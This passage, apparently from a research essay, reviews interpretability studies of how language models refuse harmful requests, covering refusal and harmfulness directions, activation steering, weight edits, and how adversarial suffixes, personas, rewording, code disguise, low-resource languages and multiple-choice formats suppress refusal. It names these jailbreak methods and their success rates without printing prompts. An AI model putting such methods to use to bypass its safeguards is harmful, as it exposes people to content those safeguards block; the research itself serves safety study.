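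Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and they contributed far less to the refusal direction, even though the harmful words were still in the prompt.

This account is plausible, but it is based on a single suffix tested on the smallest of the 13 models, and Arditi and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They also note that it appears to conflict with earlier research by Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be correct if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

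### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

Harmful requests that the model refuses cannot be used to tell harmfulness from refusal, since both are present. The two can be separated by looking at the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for these mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, so a harmful request lay closer to other harmful requests even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they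 grouped by behaviour, and the same request lay closer to the ones that the model answered. Over those few tokens, the activations apparently change from reflecting the content of the request to reflecting the coming reply.

Zhao and colleagues call a request's position among these groups the model's "belief" about harmfulness or refusal. They measured how close an activation lay to one group or the other, and "belief" may suggest more than that.

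Zhao and colleagues also found a direction for harmfulness. In Llama 2 it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the two did different things. The researchers needed a test in which recognising harm and producing a refusal would lead to different outputs.

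They solved this by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, instead of asking it to carry out the request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the ordinary answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

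The second of these results is weak evidence by itself, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". Results for plainly harmful requests are stronger evidence. The model ordinarily answers "Certainly" to these, but in an example from the conference slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". Read literally, that answer denies that the request could cause harm. A vector that made the request seem more harmful should have had the opposite effect.

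A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a LessWrong post summarising the paper, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction might just make refusal words more likely. The reply from the paper's side largely accepted the point, describing "refusal direction" as a functional name and saying that the effect may be shallow, with the vector eliciting refusal words directly. This could also explain the yoga reply, because once a model has begun with "I am unable to", an excuse is the natural continuation, whether or not anything inside the model marks yoga as dangerous.

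Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get the models to answer. On Qwen2, the detector classified 75 per cent of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little after fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful requests. In these cases, the model answered even though it had the information it needed to refuse.

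*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that refusal depends on a separate harm signal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Yeo and colleagues looked for features that influenced refusal across seven categories of harm. They labelled the features common to all seven as refusal features and those specific to some categories as harm features.

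Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 51 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning down sets of random features, each set a hundred times larger, reduced it by 5 and 19 per cent. So the harm features seem to help activate the refusal features. The labels are less certain, because a feature that represented harm in general would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature.

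### Reasoning models and a missing control

The models in these experiments reply immediately, but many newer ones are reasoning models, which first write out intermediate steps known as a chain of thought. Reblitz-Richardson looked for the same separation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The cosine between that direction and a refusal direction taken from later in the text was 0.16, similar to the figure for Llama 2.

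The result depends on where the refusal direction is taken. At the end of the request, it was almost identical to the harmfulness direction (cosine 0.98), which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to heavy overlap between the prompts used to find the two directions. Within the chain of thought, the cosine was 0.49. These results are correlational and do not show that the harmfulness signal in GPT-OSS-20B causes anything.

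To test for causation, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the "Certainly" or "No" experiment on two non-reasoning models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 8B, but the Llama result then failed a stricter test.

Adding a long steering vector can change a model's answers whatever the vector's direction. If an activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 30, the sum consists mostly of the added vector, and the answers may change simply because the addition disrupts the computation. A matched-norm control tests for this by comparing the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. Under this control, the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them towards "safe", the opposite of the expected effect. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the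 Qwen model alone.

The original experiment used other models, so this does not refute it. But it makes a random-direction control important for any claim that steering has changed what a model recognises and not just what it writes. Correlations and experiments with features now give broad support to the separation of harmfulness from refusal, but the causal evidence from this test is weaker than the 2025 results suggested.

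*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) concludes that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the activations and the text that the model has already written. It reports that steering was only partly effective when the model's chain of thought was left unchanged, and more effective when the model could rewrite it under the influence of the vector. Altered reasoning also had an effect without any steering.

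Reblitz-Richardson found that text alone could change whether GPT-OSS-20B refused. When the chain of thought began with an argument that a benign request was suspect, the model refused in all seven cases. The opposite argument turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten in a repeat. These effects are large, though they come from very small samples.

The activations also moved along the refusal direction, but they moved just as far along about one in five random directions. The movement along the refusal direction therefore may not explain the change in refusal.

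### Different inputs suppress different signals

If a model recognises harm and refuses in separate steps, an input could interfere with either step, and the number of refusals would not show which. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two failures need different repairs. A model that no longer recognises harm may need more or better safety data, while one that recognises harm but does not refuse needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

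*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for three kinds of successful adversarial input, which gave the model a persona to play, reworded the request, or disguised it as computer code. The table shows the pattern in Llama. The pattern in Qwen was similar. "During the reply" refers to separate measurements taken while the model was writing.

| Input | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
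|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording | Low | High | High |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona suppresses refusal but not recognition of harm, the pattern Zhao and colleagues reported for some adversarial inputs. Disguising a request as code suppresses both recognition and refusal, so the activations before the reply begins look much like those for a harmless request.

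When requests were reworded, the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. This is an exception to the claim, which Chua and colleagues make in parts of their paper, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Either refusal depends on more than this one signal, or they measured the signal at a place where it does not determine the reply.

Yeo and colleagues studied harmful requests reworded to look harmless. Compared with plain versions that the models refused, successful rewordings reduced the refusal features by 73 per cent in Gemma and 40 per cent in Llama, and the harm features by 49 and 10 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups tested, Yeo and colleagues found that rewording mainly weakened refusal, whereas Chua and colleagues found that it mainly hid the harm. The two groups used different prompts and defined the signals differently. Some of what Yeo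 and colleagues count as refusal may be what Chua and colleagues would call harmfulness.

Chua and colleagues also measured the two signals while the model was writing. Even when the harmfulness signal was low before the reply, it rose as harmful text appeared, strongly for the rewordings and moderately for the code. By then the model had already started to comply, and the signal came too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues use this finding to design a training method that links the two signals before and during a reply.

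The clear pattern in the table comes from a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost perpendicular. In the middle layers they nearly coincide, so they are separate only in parts of the model's computation. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five model families, but the detailed measurements of adversarial inputs come from two fairly small models.

### Changing only the language or the format

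An input can change whether a model refuses without being adversarial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages and gave them to three models. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with in three of the 14 languages.

| Model | English | Korean | Yoruba |
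|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages and that one taken from English also controlled refusal in the others, so the models did not have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. In many languages other than English, however, the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less well, which left the refusal signal weak.

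This looks like the "mismatched generalization" that Wei and colleagues described, which is a gap in what safety training covers rather than a conflict between objectives. The model has a refusal mechanism, but a prompt in Yoruba does not activate it strongly enough.

The format of a question can also change whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, presenting the questions both with the answer options and as open questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended attempts. Llama chose the correct option about as often for questions it tended to refuse in open form as for those it always answered, so its refusals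 did not reflect ignorance.

In Llama, the cosine with the refusal direction was between 0.11 and 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused. It fell below 0.04 when the same questions were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for benign questions. The corresponding difference in Qwen was small and noisy. Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect on refusal in both models to the instruction about how to answer, not to the presence of the options.

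A model that answers a multiple-choice question may not be behaving badly, because a letter reveals much less than a written explanation. The result is more of a problem for safety testing, because a multiple-choice score can show what a model knows without showing whether it would refuse to explain it.

Epifantsev and colleagues also found rare evidence of two trained behaviours, following a required answer format and refusing, competing within one run. They identified the attention heads that contributed most to answering with a letter and switched off ten of them in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Following the required format therefore seems to suppress refusal in Llama. But the effect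 was modest, since the letter remained far more likely than a refusal, and switching off the corresponding heads in Qwen did not restore refusal.

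## What follows from the fact that no weight changed

In the steering and adversarial-input experiments, the same weights produced a refusal in one run and compliance in another. This shows that the weights alone do not determine whether a model refuses, but it does not show that any conflict between safety and helpfulness must lie outside the weights.

### The argument step by step

1. A safety-trained model refuses a request, then complies when somebody alters its activations or its input.
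2. Nobody updates any weight between the two runs.
3. Overlap between updates is a relation between weight changes. If there are no changes, the overlap is either zero or undefined.
4. So safety can give way to compliance without any overlap between updates, which means that such overlap is not necessary for it.

Arditi and colleagues made models answer harmful requests by altering only their activations, which is enough to establish the first two steps.

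Whether the overlap is zero or undefined depends on how one measures it. Ponkshe and colleagues use an "energy-kept ratio", which is the share of an update's squared size that lies within a chosen subspace. If $\Delta$ is the update and $P$ keeps only the part inside the subspace, the ratio is

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}.$$

When $\Delta = 0$, this expression is zero divided by zero. So are the cosine between two updates and the intersection over union of two sets of changed weights. A plain dot product gives zero. None of these measures gives a positive overlap, which is enough for the argument.

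The reasoning is valid. A condition is necessary for an outcome only if the outcome never happens without it, so a single counterexample is enough to rule that out. Someone who gets lung cancer without having smoked shows that smoking isn't necessary for lung cancer, but not that smoking causes few cancers. Overlap between updates could similarly cause many of the failures that follow fine-tuning, even though steering can defeat refusal without any such overlap.

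No weight changed between the two runs, but every model in these experiments had already been trained for helpfulness and safety, and those earlier updates may have overlapped heavily. Their effects were present in both runs. Somebody who believes that overlap during training left refusals fragile can therefore accept all four steps. Refuting that belief would require a model whose helpfulness and safety updates had never overlapped but whose refusals were still fragile.

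### A competition between separate weights

It is easy to construct such a model on paper. Suppose a model reduces each request to two activations, $h_1$, which registers harm, and $h_2$, which registers pressure to comply. It refuses if

$$2 \cdot h_1 - 1 \cdot h_2 > 0.$$

The weights are 2 and 1. With $h = (1, 1)$ the score is 1, so the model refuses. With $h = (1, 3)$ the score is $-1$, so it complies. The increase in the second entry of $h$ might come from a vector somebody added to the activations, or from different wording in the prompt.

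Suppose also that safety training set only the first weight and helpfulness training set only the second, so their updates never overlapped. Each weight multiplies its own signal, and neither weight changes between the two requests. Safety and helpfulness compete only when the model subtracts one product from the other. In principle, then, they can compete without any past overlap in their training updates, although this example cannot show how real models became fragile.

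A model can also switch from refusal to compliance because the harm signal has fallen while the pressure has stayed the same. With $h = (0.4, 1)$, the pressure is the same as in the request the model refused, but the harm signal is lower, so the score is $-0.2$ and the model complies. Counting refusals cannot distinguish a weaker harm signal from increased pressure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes an attempt to distinguish them in real models by reading their activations, but the study withdrew it because the evidence was not good enough.

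Something like this competition occurs in real language models, though the clearest example doesn't involve safety. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that stated a falsehood, such as "The iPhone was developed by Google", and then repeated the sentence without its last word. A model could complete it with "Apple", which it had learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small gave the learned answer in only 4 per cent of cases, while Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, gave it in 30 per cent.

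Ortu and colleagues then increased two attention values in GPT-2 and three in Pythia, and both models chose the true word over the copied one half the time. These values are activations, although papers often call them "attention weights", and the parameters stayed the same. The attention heads involved mainly lowered the score of the copied word and did little to raise the score of the true one. If $h_1$ stood for recall and $h_2$ for copying, the intervention would mostly have reduced $h_2$.

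It is less certain how far this account generalises. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, and the intervention did not work in GPT-2 on subjects that were rare in the original prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) points to a disagreement about whether the heads suppress false statements specifically or any repeated words.

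Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, so the model could no longer finish it in the same way. This markedly lowered the false answer's score. Like refusal, then, the outcome depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on direct changes to activations. It seems safe to say that fixed weights can support two competing tendencies, but not that a few identifiable heads always determine which one prevails.

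### Shared weights without a conflict

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Take a model with a single weight, $w$, and a signal $x$ that is $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones. Let the probability of refusal be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}.$$

When $w = 1$, the model refuses 73 per cent of harmful requests and answers 73 per cent of harmless ones. When $w = 2$, both figures rise to 88 per cent. Training for either objective would increase the same weight, so the two objectives overlap completely in what they change. They don't conflict, because their gradients point in the same direction.

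Li and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise what a harmful request means before it can refuse, and that recognising meaning is part of its ordinary ability. Improving the weights that help a model understand requests could therefore make it both safer and more helpful.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the amount of overlap can also be a poor guide to its effects. The energy-kept ratio was about the same along the leading directions of the alignment change as along random directions, and it was similar for mathematical and harmful updates. Yet the leading directions affected behaviour more. Ponkshe and colleagues attribute this to the model's general sensitivity to change along those directions.

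So a refusal can give way without any overlap between updates. Overlap alone is also not enough to produce a conflict, though it can contribute to one, as in the thermostat example.

Cai and colleagues call gradient conflict "a necessary but insufficient condition for risk", meaning the risk that safety training will damage a model's general abilities. They appear to disagree about necessity, but an experiment without training cannot test their claim. Fine-tuning experiments can test claims of this kind, and those by Guo and colleagues count against a similar claim about damage to safety.

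### "In function rather than in weights"

That the weights stayed the same does not establish the stronger conclusion that the conflict lies in function rather than in weights. The model with weights 2 and 1 makes this conclusion appealing, because the two signals interact only when the model compares them.

An adversarial input changes neither a model's weights nor its function, which is its mapping from every possible input to an output. The model computes the same function on different text, just as $2h_1 - h_2$ is the same formula at $(1, 1)$ and at $(1, 3)$. If the conflict could not be in the weights because they stayed the same, it could not be in the function either.

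Steering differs slightly because it interrupts the computation, which changes how the model maps text to replies while the steering is applied. But the layers after the intervention still compute the same function of the activations they receive, so the comparison is unchanged.

The mistake is to confuse what explains the difference between two runs with what explains the behaviour in each. Genetics has a well-known version of this mistake. The heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variation in a population that is due to genetic variation,

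$$h_b^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P},$$

where $V_G$ is the genetic variance and $V_P$ the total variance in the trait. In a field of genetically identical wheat plants growing on uneven soil, $V_G$ is zero, so the heritability of height is zero. Nobody would conclude that genes have nothing to do with how tall wheat grows.

According to the *Heritability* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the methods for assessing heritability give no information about what causes an individual's development. A genetics textbook from Macmillan calls the determination of a characteristic and the determination of its variation "two very different things". An experiment on a frozen model is like a field of genetically identical plants. The weights explain none of the variation between runs because the experimenter held them fixed.

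Testing what the weights contribute requires changing them while keeping the input the same. In the model with weights 2 and 1, changing the first weight to 4 raises the score for $h = (1, 3)$ from $-1$ to 1, so the model refuses again. Real models also respond differently to the same input. Llama 3.1 8B complied with many more of Wang and colleagues' Yoruba prompts than Gemma 2 9B did. The prompts cannot explain this gap, but differences in the models' design may contribute to it as well as differences in their weights.

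In *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets something off, and a structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. Pressing a button makes a doorbell ring, but the wiring explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. In a frozen model, the added vector or the altered prompt is the trigger, and training is a structuring cause.

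It is still reasonable to single out the trigger. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) discusses biologists' habit of treating genes as causes and the rest of the cell as background. Both are equally necessary for producing a trait, but Waters argues that they are not on a par. Similarly, the vector explains why one run ended in compliance and another in refusal, but it is a poor explanation of why the model's behavior could be changed that way at all.

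There is direct evidence that training built the structure for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B with its nearest equivalent in the same model before safety training. The cosine similarity between them was about twice what matched random directions would suggest, but still only 0.155, so the refusal direction was mostly new. By contrast, the directions associated with moral content had formed before safety training, which rotated them by about 40 degrees and then changed them no further.

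Reblitz-Richardson also swapped larger and larger parts of the moral information between 42 matched pairs of requests. Moral judgements shifted more as the parts grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level a single harm direction could produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly. The main causal result comes from OLMo-3 alone, so the contrast between models is tentative. If the contrast holds, even what counts as a reason to refuse depends on the weights.

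A model's function is what its weights compute within a given design, so the two are not alternatives. It is often useful to describe a conflict in terms of function without mentioning particular weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, weights of 4 and 2 would give the same decisions as 2 and 1. But describing the conflict this way does not place it outside the weights.

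### Weights that serve both objectives

A further objection is that an experiment with no updates cannot show whether the existing weights serve both objectives. For example, a model could compute $w \cdot (2h_1 - h_2)$, where the 2 is built into the design and training sets only $w$. With $w = 1$, it refuses and complies in the same cases as the model with two separate weights, but both signals pass through a single shared weight. The refusals and compliance alone therefore cannot show which model produced them.

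Chen and colleagues found signs of such sharing when they copied activations between a helpful model and a safe one, without updating any parameters during the tests. The copied activations came from a separately trained model, so this is not strictly a case of one set of weights. But the training left the original weights unchanged and learned multipliers for the activations as extra parameters. The two models therefore shared nearly all their weights, yet used the same neurons in different ways.

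Li and colleagues looked more directly for weights shared by safety and ordinary tasks. Two of their methods, SNIP and Wanda, score the weights of a finished model without further training, and both pointed to such shared weights. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may depend on circuitry that is "distributed, dynamic, and input-dependent". That would explain why no fixed region stands out, but such circuitry would still consist of weights.

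Gradients can conflict even if nobody updates the model, because one can compute a gradient without changing any weights. Cai and colleagues computed theirs before they began any safety training. So leaving a model's weights unchanged doesn't measure its gradient conflict, which could have any value.

The model with two separate weights shows how large that conflict can be. Suppose it receives the harmful request, with $h = (1, 3)$, and a harmless but alarming-sounding one, with $h = (0.5, 1.5)$, and complies with both. If training rewards a wider margin in the right direction, safety training will push the two weights along $(1, -3)$ to raise the first request's score, and helpfulness training will push them along $(-0.5, 1.5)$ to lower the second's. These directions are exactly opposite, so the gradients conflict as much as they can, even though no weight has changed.

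No choice of the two weights can make the model refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. The activations for the harmless request are exactly half those for the harmful one, so the two scores always have the same sign. Earlier layers would have to represent the requests differently. But if the harmless request had $h = (0, 1)$, raising the first weight to 4 would restore the refusal without changing the harmless request's score. The model stops refusing at $(1, 3)$ in either case, so the failure does not show whether the conflict is avoidable.

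The example also shows that "separate weights" can be misleading. Each weight handles only one signal, but the comparison makes both objectives depend on both weights. Competition in the comparison is therefore compatible with the objectives sharing weights, and may even cause them to.

The table shows which kinds of overlap the argument applies to. It divides overlap between updates into two kinds because the argument applies only to updates made between the runs.

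| Kind of overlap | Does it require an update? | What follows if no weight changed between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Updates between the refusal and the compliance changed the same weights | Yes | This did not happen, so it is not necessary for refusal to give way |
| Updates in earlier training changed the same weights | Yes, before either run | Nothing |
| Both objectives depend on the same existing weights | No | Nothing |
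| The gradients of the two objectives point in opposing directions | No | Nothing |

Testing the role of earlier training would require a different experiment. Researchers could train otherwise similar models that differ in how much their safety and helpfulness updates overlap, then apply the same steering and adversarial inputs to each. If the models with less overlap stopped refusing just as easily, that would be evidence that the overlap was not the cause. It would not show whether a competing objective had overridden the refusals or the refusals had simply been weak.

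## How steering, prompts and weight edits relate

In the steering and adversarial-input experiments, the experimenters got models to comply instead of refuse without updating any weights. But for both common forms of steering, there is a model with different weights that computes the same thing without intervention. For a prompt, there is something similar but much stranger. If "zero weight change" is only one of two correct descriptions of a computation, we can't infer much from it about where a conflict lies.

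### Steering as a weight edit

Many steps inside a transformer multiply a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Some also add a bias $b$, a fixed vector that training sets along with the other weights. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $m$ to the result gives

$$(Wx + b) + mv = Wx + (b + mv).$$

The two sides of the equation differ only in where the brackets are. The left side describes adding a vector while the original model runs, and the right side describes running a model with a different bias and no intervention.

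Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to bring several methods under one formula,

$$h' = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2 \Delta b),$$

where $h$ is the activation going into the step and $h'$ the one coming out. Fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$, LoRA normally changes only $W$, and adding a vector changes only $b$.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", by which they mean weight matrices. Any matrix maps the zero vector to itself, so no change to $W$ can add the same non-zero vector to every output. That requires a bias, and some models, such as Llama, have none in the parts that write to the residual stream. Making the steering permanent in these models would mean adding one, which is a small change to the model's design as well as to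 its weights. A fixed bias can replace steering only if the steering adds the same vector at every position of every prompt, because the bias cannot be applied to some requests and not to others.

Removing a component needs no bias at all. If $u$ is a unit vector and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, then multiplying by $I - uu^\top$ removes the component along $u$. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so

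$$(I - uu^\top)(Wx) = \big((I - uu^\top)W\big)x.$$

The left side removes the component from an activation during a run. The right side uses an edited weight matrix, $(I - uu^\top)W$, and leaves the activation alone. With $u = (0.6,\ 0.8)$,

$$I - uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $W$ multiplies everything by 5 and $x = (1, 0)$, so that $Wx = (5, 0)$. Removing the component gives $(3.2,\ -2.4)$, as in the wedding example. Editing the matrix first gives

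$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -2.4 \\ -2.4 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying this by $(1, 0)$ gives $(3.2,\ -2.4)$ again. The two procedures agree for every other $x$ too. They also agree for a whole model, as long as the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, because removing a component from a sum is the same as removing it from each term.

Steering, like prompting and unlike fine-tuning, leaves a model's weights unchanged, but algebraically it can be written as a weight edit. The single-direction study relied on this equivalence when it used edited weights to test ordinary abilities.

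The two versions differ in who can apply them and how long they last. They also differ if training continues, because further updates can alter an edit made in the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters to remove a refusal component, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary collection of instructions and replies, about 0.1 per cent of which were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61 per cent.

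During fine-tuning, the models recovered most of the behaviour by changing other weights, without restoring the component that the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues measured how much of that component had returned to the weight matrices, on a scale where 0 means the edit is intact and 1 means the component is back at its original size. The average across all their runs was 0.004. Someone who compared only the weights along that direction would therefore conclude that the edit had survived, even though most of its effect on refusals was gone.

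After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent. Glass and colleagues think the training signal against the edit was weaker in that case, and they warn against attributing the difference to the training method, because the data also differed. An edit that shortened the models' replies also persisted after reinforcement learning, but it persisted after fine-tuning in only some models.

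### Where the equivalence stops

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it is less obvious that steering could reproduce its effect. A simple example shows that adding a fixed amount to an activation can match a weight change on one input but not on another. Let the output be $w_2 w_1 h$, with weights $w_2 = 2$ and $w_1 = 3$ and an activation of $h = 5$, which makes 30. Raising $h$ by 0.1 gives 30.6, and so does raising $w_1$ by 0.06. But if another input produces $h = 10$, the original output is 60, and the same changes give 60.6 with steering and 61.2 with the new weight. To match the weight change on both inputs, steering would have to add 2 per cent of $h$ instead of a fixed 0.1.

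Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the same comparison for the feed-forward part used in most current models,

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed curved function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, a small change to $h$ has the same form of effect as small changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$. The equations differ by one term, which comes from changing $W_d$. Steering before the feed-forward part can't supply that term, but steering after it can.

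Adila and colleagues then trained small steering modules on several tasks and came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the average accuracy of full fine-tuning, while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. Like the 2 per cent rule above, their modules calculate a new adjustment from each activation. Most refusal experiments use constant vectors, which are much cruder, so this result doesn't show that constant vectors can do whatever fine-tuning does.

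Steering and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other can't. A feed-forward part adds its result $F(x)$ to its input $x$, giving $x + F(x)$. Adila and colleagues use the example $F(x) = \max(0, x)$, which turns the inputs $-1$ and $1$ into the outputs $-1$ and $2$. Steering that rescales the total can change these outputs to $-2$ and $4$, but not to $-1$ and $3$, because it can't treat $x$ and $F(x)$ differently. Fine-tuning that rescales $F$ can produce $-1$ and $3$, but not $-2$ and $4$, because it leaves $x$ unchanged. Producing $-2$ and $3$ requires both methods. In their experiments, training both together beat either one alone by up to 3.8 per cent.

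Some evidence suggests that the methods also behave alike in practice. Xu and colleagues modified Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B by fine-tuning selected weights, using LoRA and adding vectors, and varied the strength of each method. The models' preference for the target concept at first rose steadily with strength and then levelled off. Their ability to write something coherent and on-topic was greatest when the intervention was close to zero and fell as it grew in either direction. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods. This similarity is more informative than the shared formula, which is loose enough to fit nearly any change to a linear step. However, the experiments don't measure conflict between safety and helpfulness, because "utility" in them means only that a reply makes sense and does the task.

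### A prompt as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, has the same effect on a token as a particular weight update.

Take a prompt that includes an instruction, and consider one later token. Call the attention part's output at this token $a$ when the instruction is missing and $a + \delta$ when it is there. Dherin and colleagues call $\delta$ the context vector. The feed-forward part then multiplies whatever it receives by a weight matrix $W$. To get the effect of the instruction without the instruction, one needs a patch $M$ such that

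$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + \delta), \quad \text{or} \quad Ma = W\delta.$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

which exists whenever $a$ is not zero. It has rank one, meaning that whatever vector it multiplies, the result is a multiple of a single vector, $W\delta$.

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 2)$. Then

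$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patched matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$, which is $a + \delta$, as intended. But if a different token's attention output without the instruction is $a = (0, 1)$, the patched matrix leaves it unchanged, because the patch acts only on the part of a vector that lies along the original $a$.

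The instruction may well affect that token too. Suppose its context vector is also $(0, 2)$, so the right answer is $(0, 3)$. A larger patch, with 2 in both entries of the bottom row, gives the right answer for both tokens. But it turns a third token, with $a = (1, 1)$, into $(1, 5)$ instead of the correct $(1, 3)$. In general, each token needs its own patch, and Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed update can represent a prompt exactly in an ordinary transformer.

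They also fitted a fixed patch that came as close as possible for a sample of tokens. The patch worked better on new tokens as the sample grew from 1 to 100 tokens, but the model was a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems.

The theorem is exact, and later papers have removed most of its simplifications. The basic version leaves out the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past its attention and feed-forward parts. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token position, to later layers and to the normalisation steps in real transformers. The prompt then corresponds to a rank-one weight change plus a bias change, which resembles a steering vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves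 a version for the design of Google's Gemma models, provided that certain intermediate values are not zero. Dherin and colleagues found that the prompted and patched computations agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer.

Dherin and colleagues call these updates "implicit" because the model never carries them out. They belong to a different computation that would give the same result.

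If the context vector were the same for every token, a prompt would be a steering vector, and a change of bias could replace it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested this by generating a reply with a steering instruction in the prompt, running the same reply through the model without the instruction, and subtracting the activations. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They then trained steering modules to imitate this pattern by choosing a strength for each token, and these modules did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks. So it is reasonable to treat a prompt as steering, but the vector researchers usually add, with the same strength at every token, does not closely match a prompt's effect.

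The theorem makes trouble for the claim that overlap between updates must be zero or undefined when no weight has changed. An adversarial prompt also has a rank-one equivalent at each token, and one could calculate how far that overlaps with the update from helpfulness training. But it is hard to say what the number would mean. It would differ from token to token, and it would depend on having chosen the smallest patch, when

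$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 7 \\ 2 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

has exactly the same effect on $(1, 0)$ as the patch in the example.

### Measures that depend on the description

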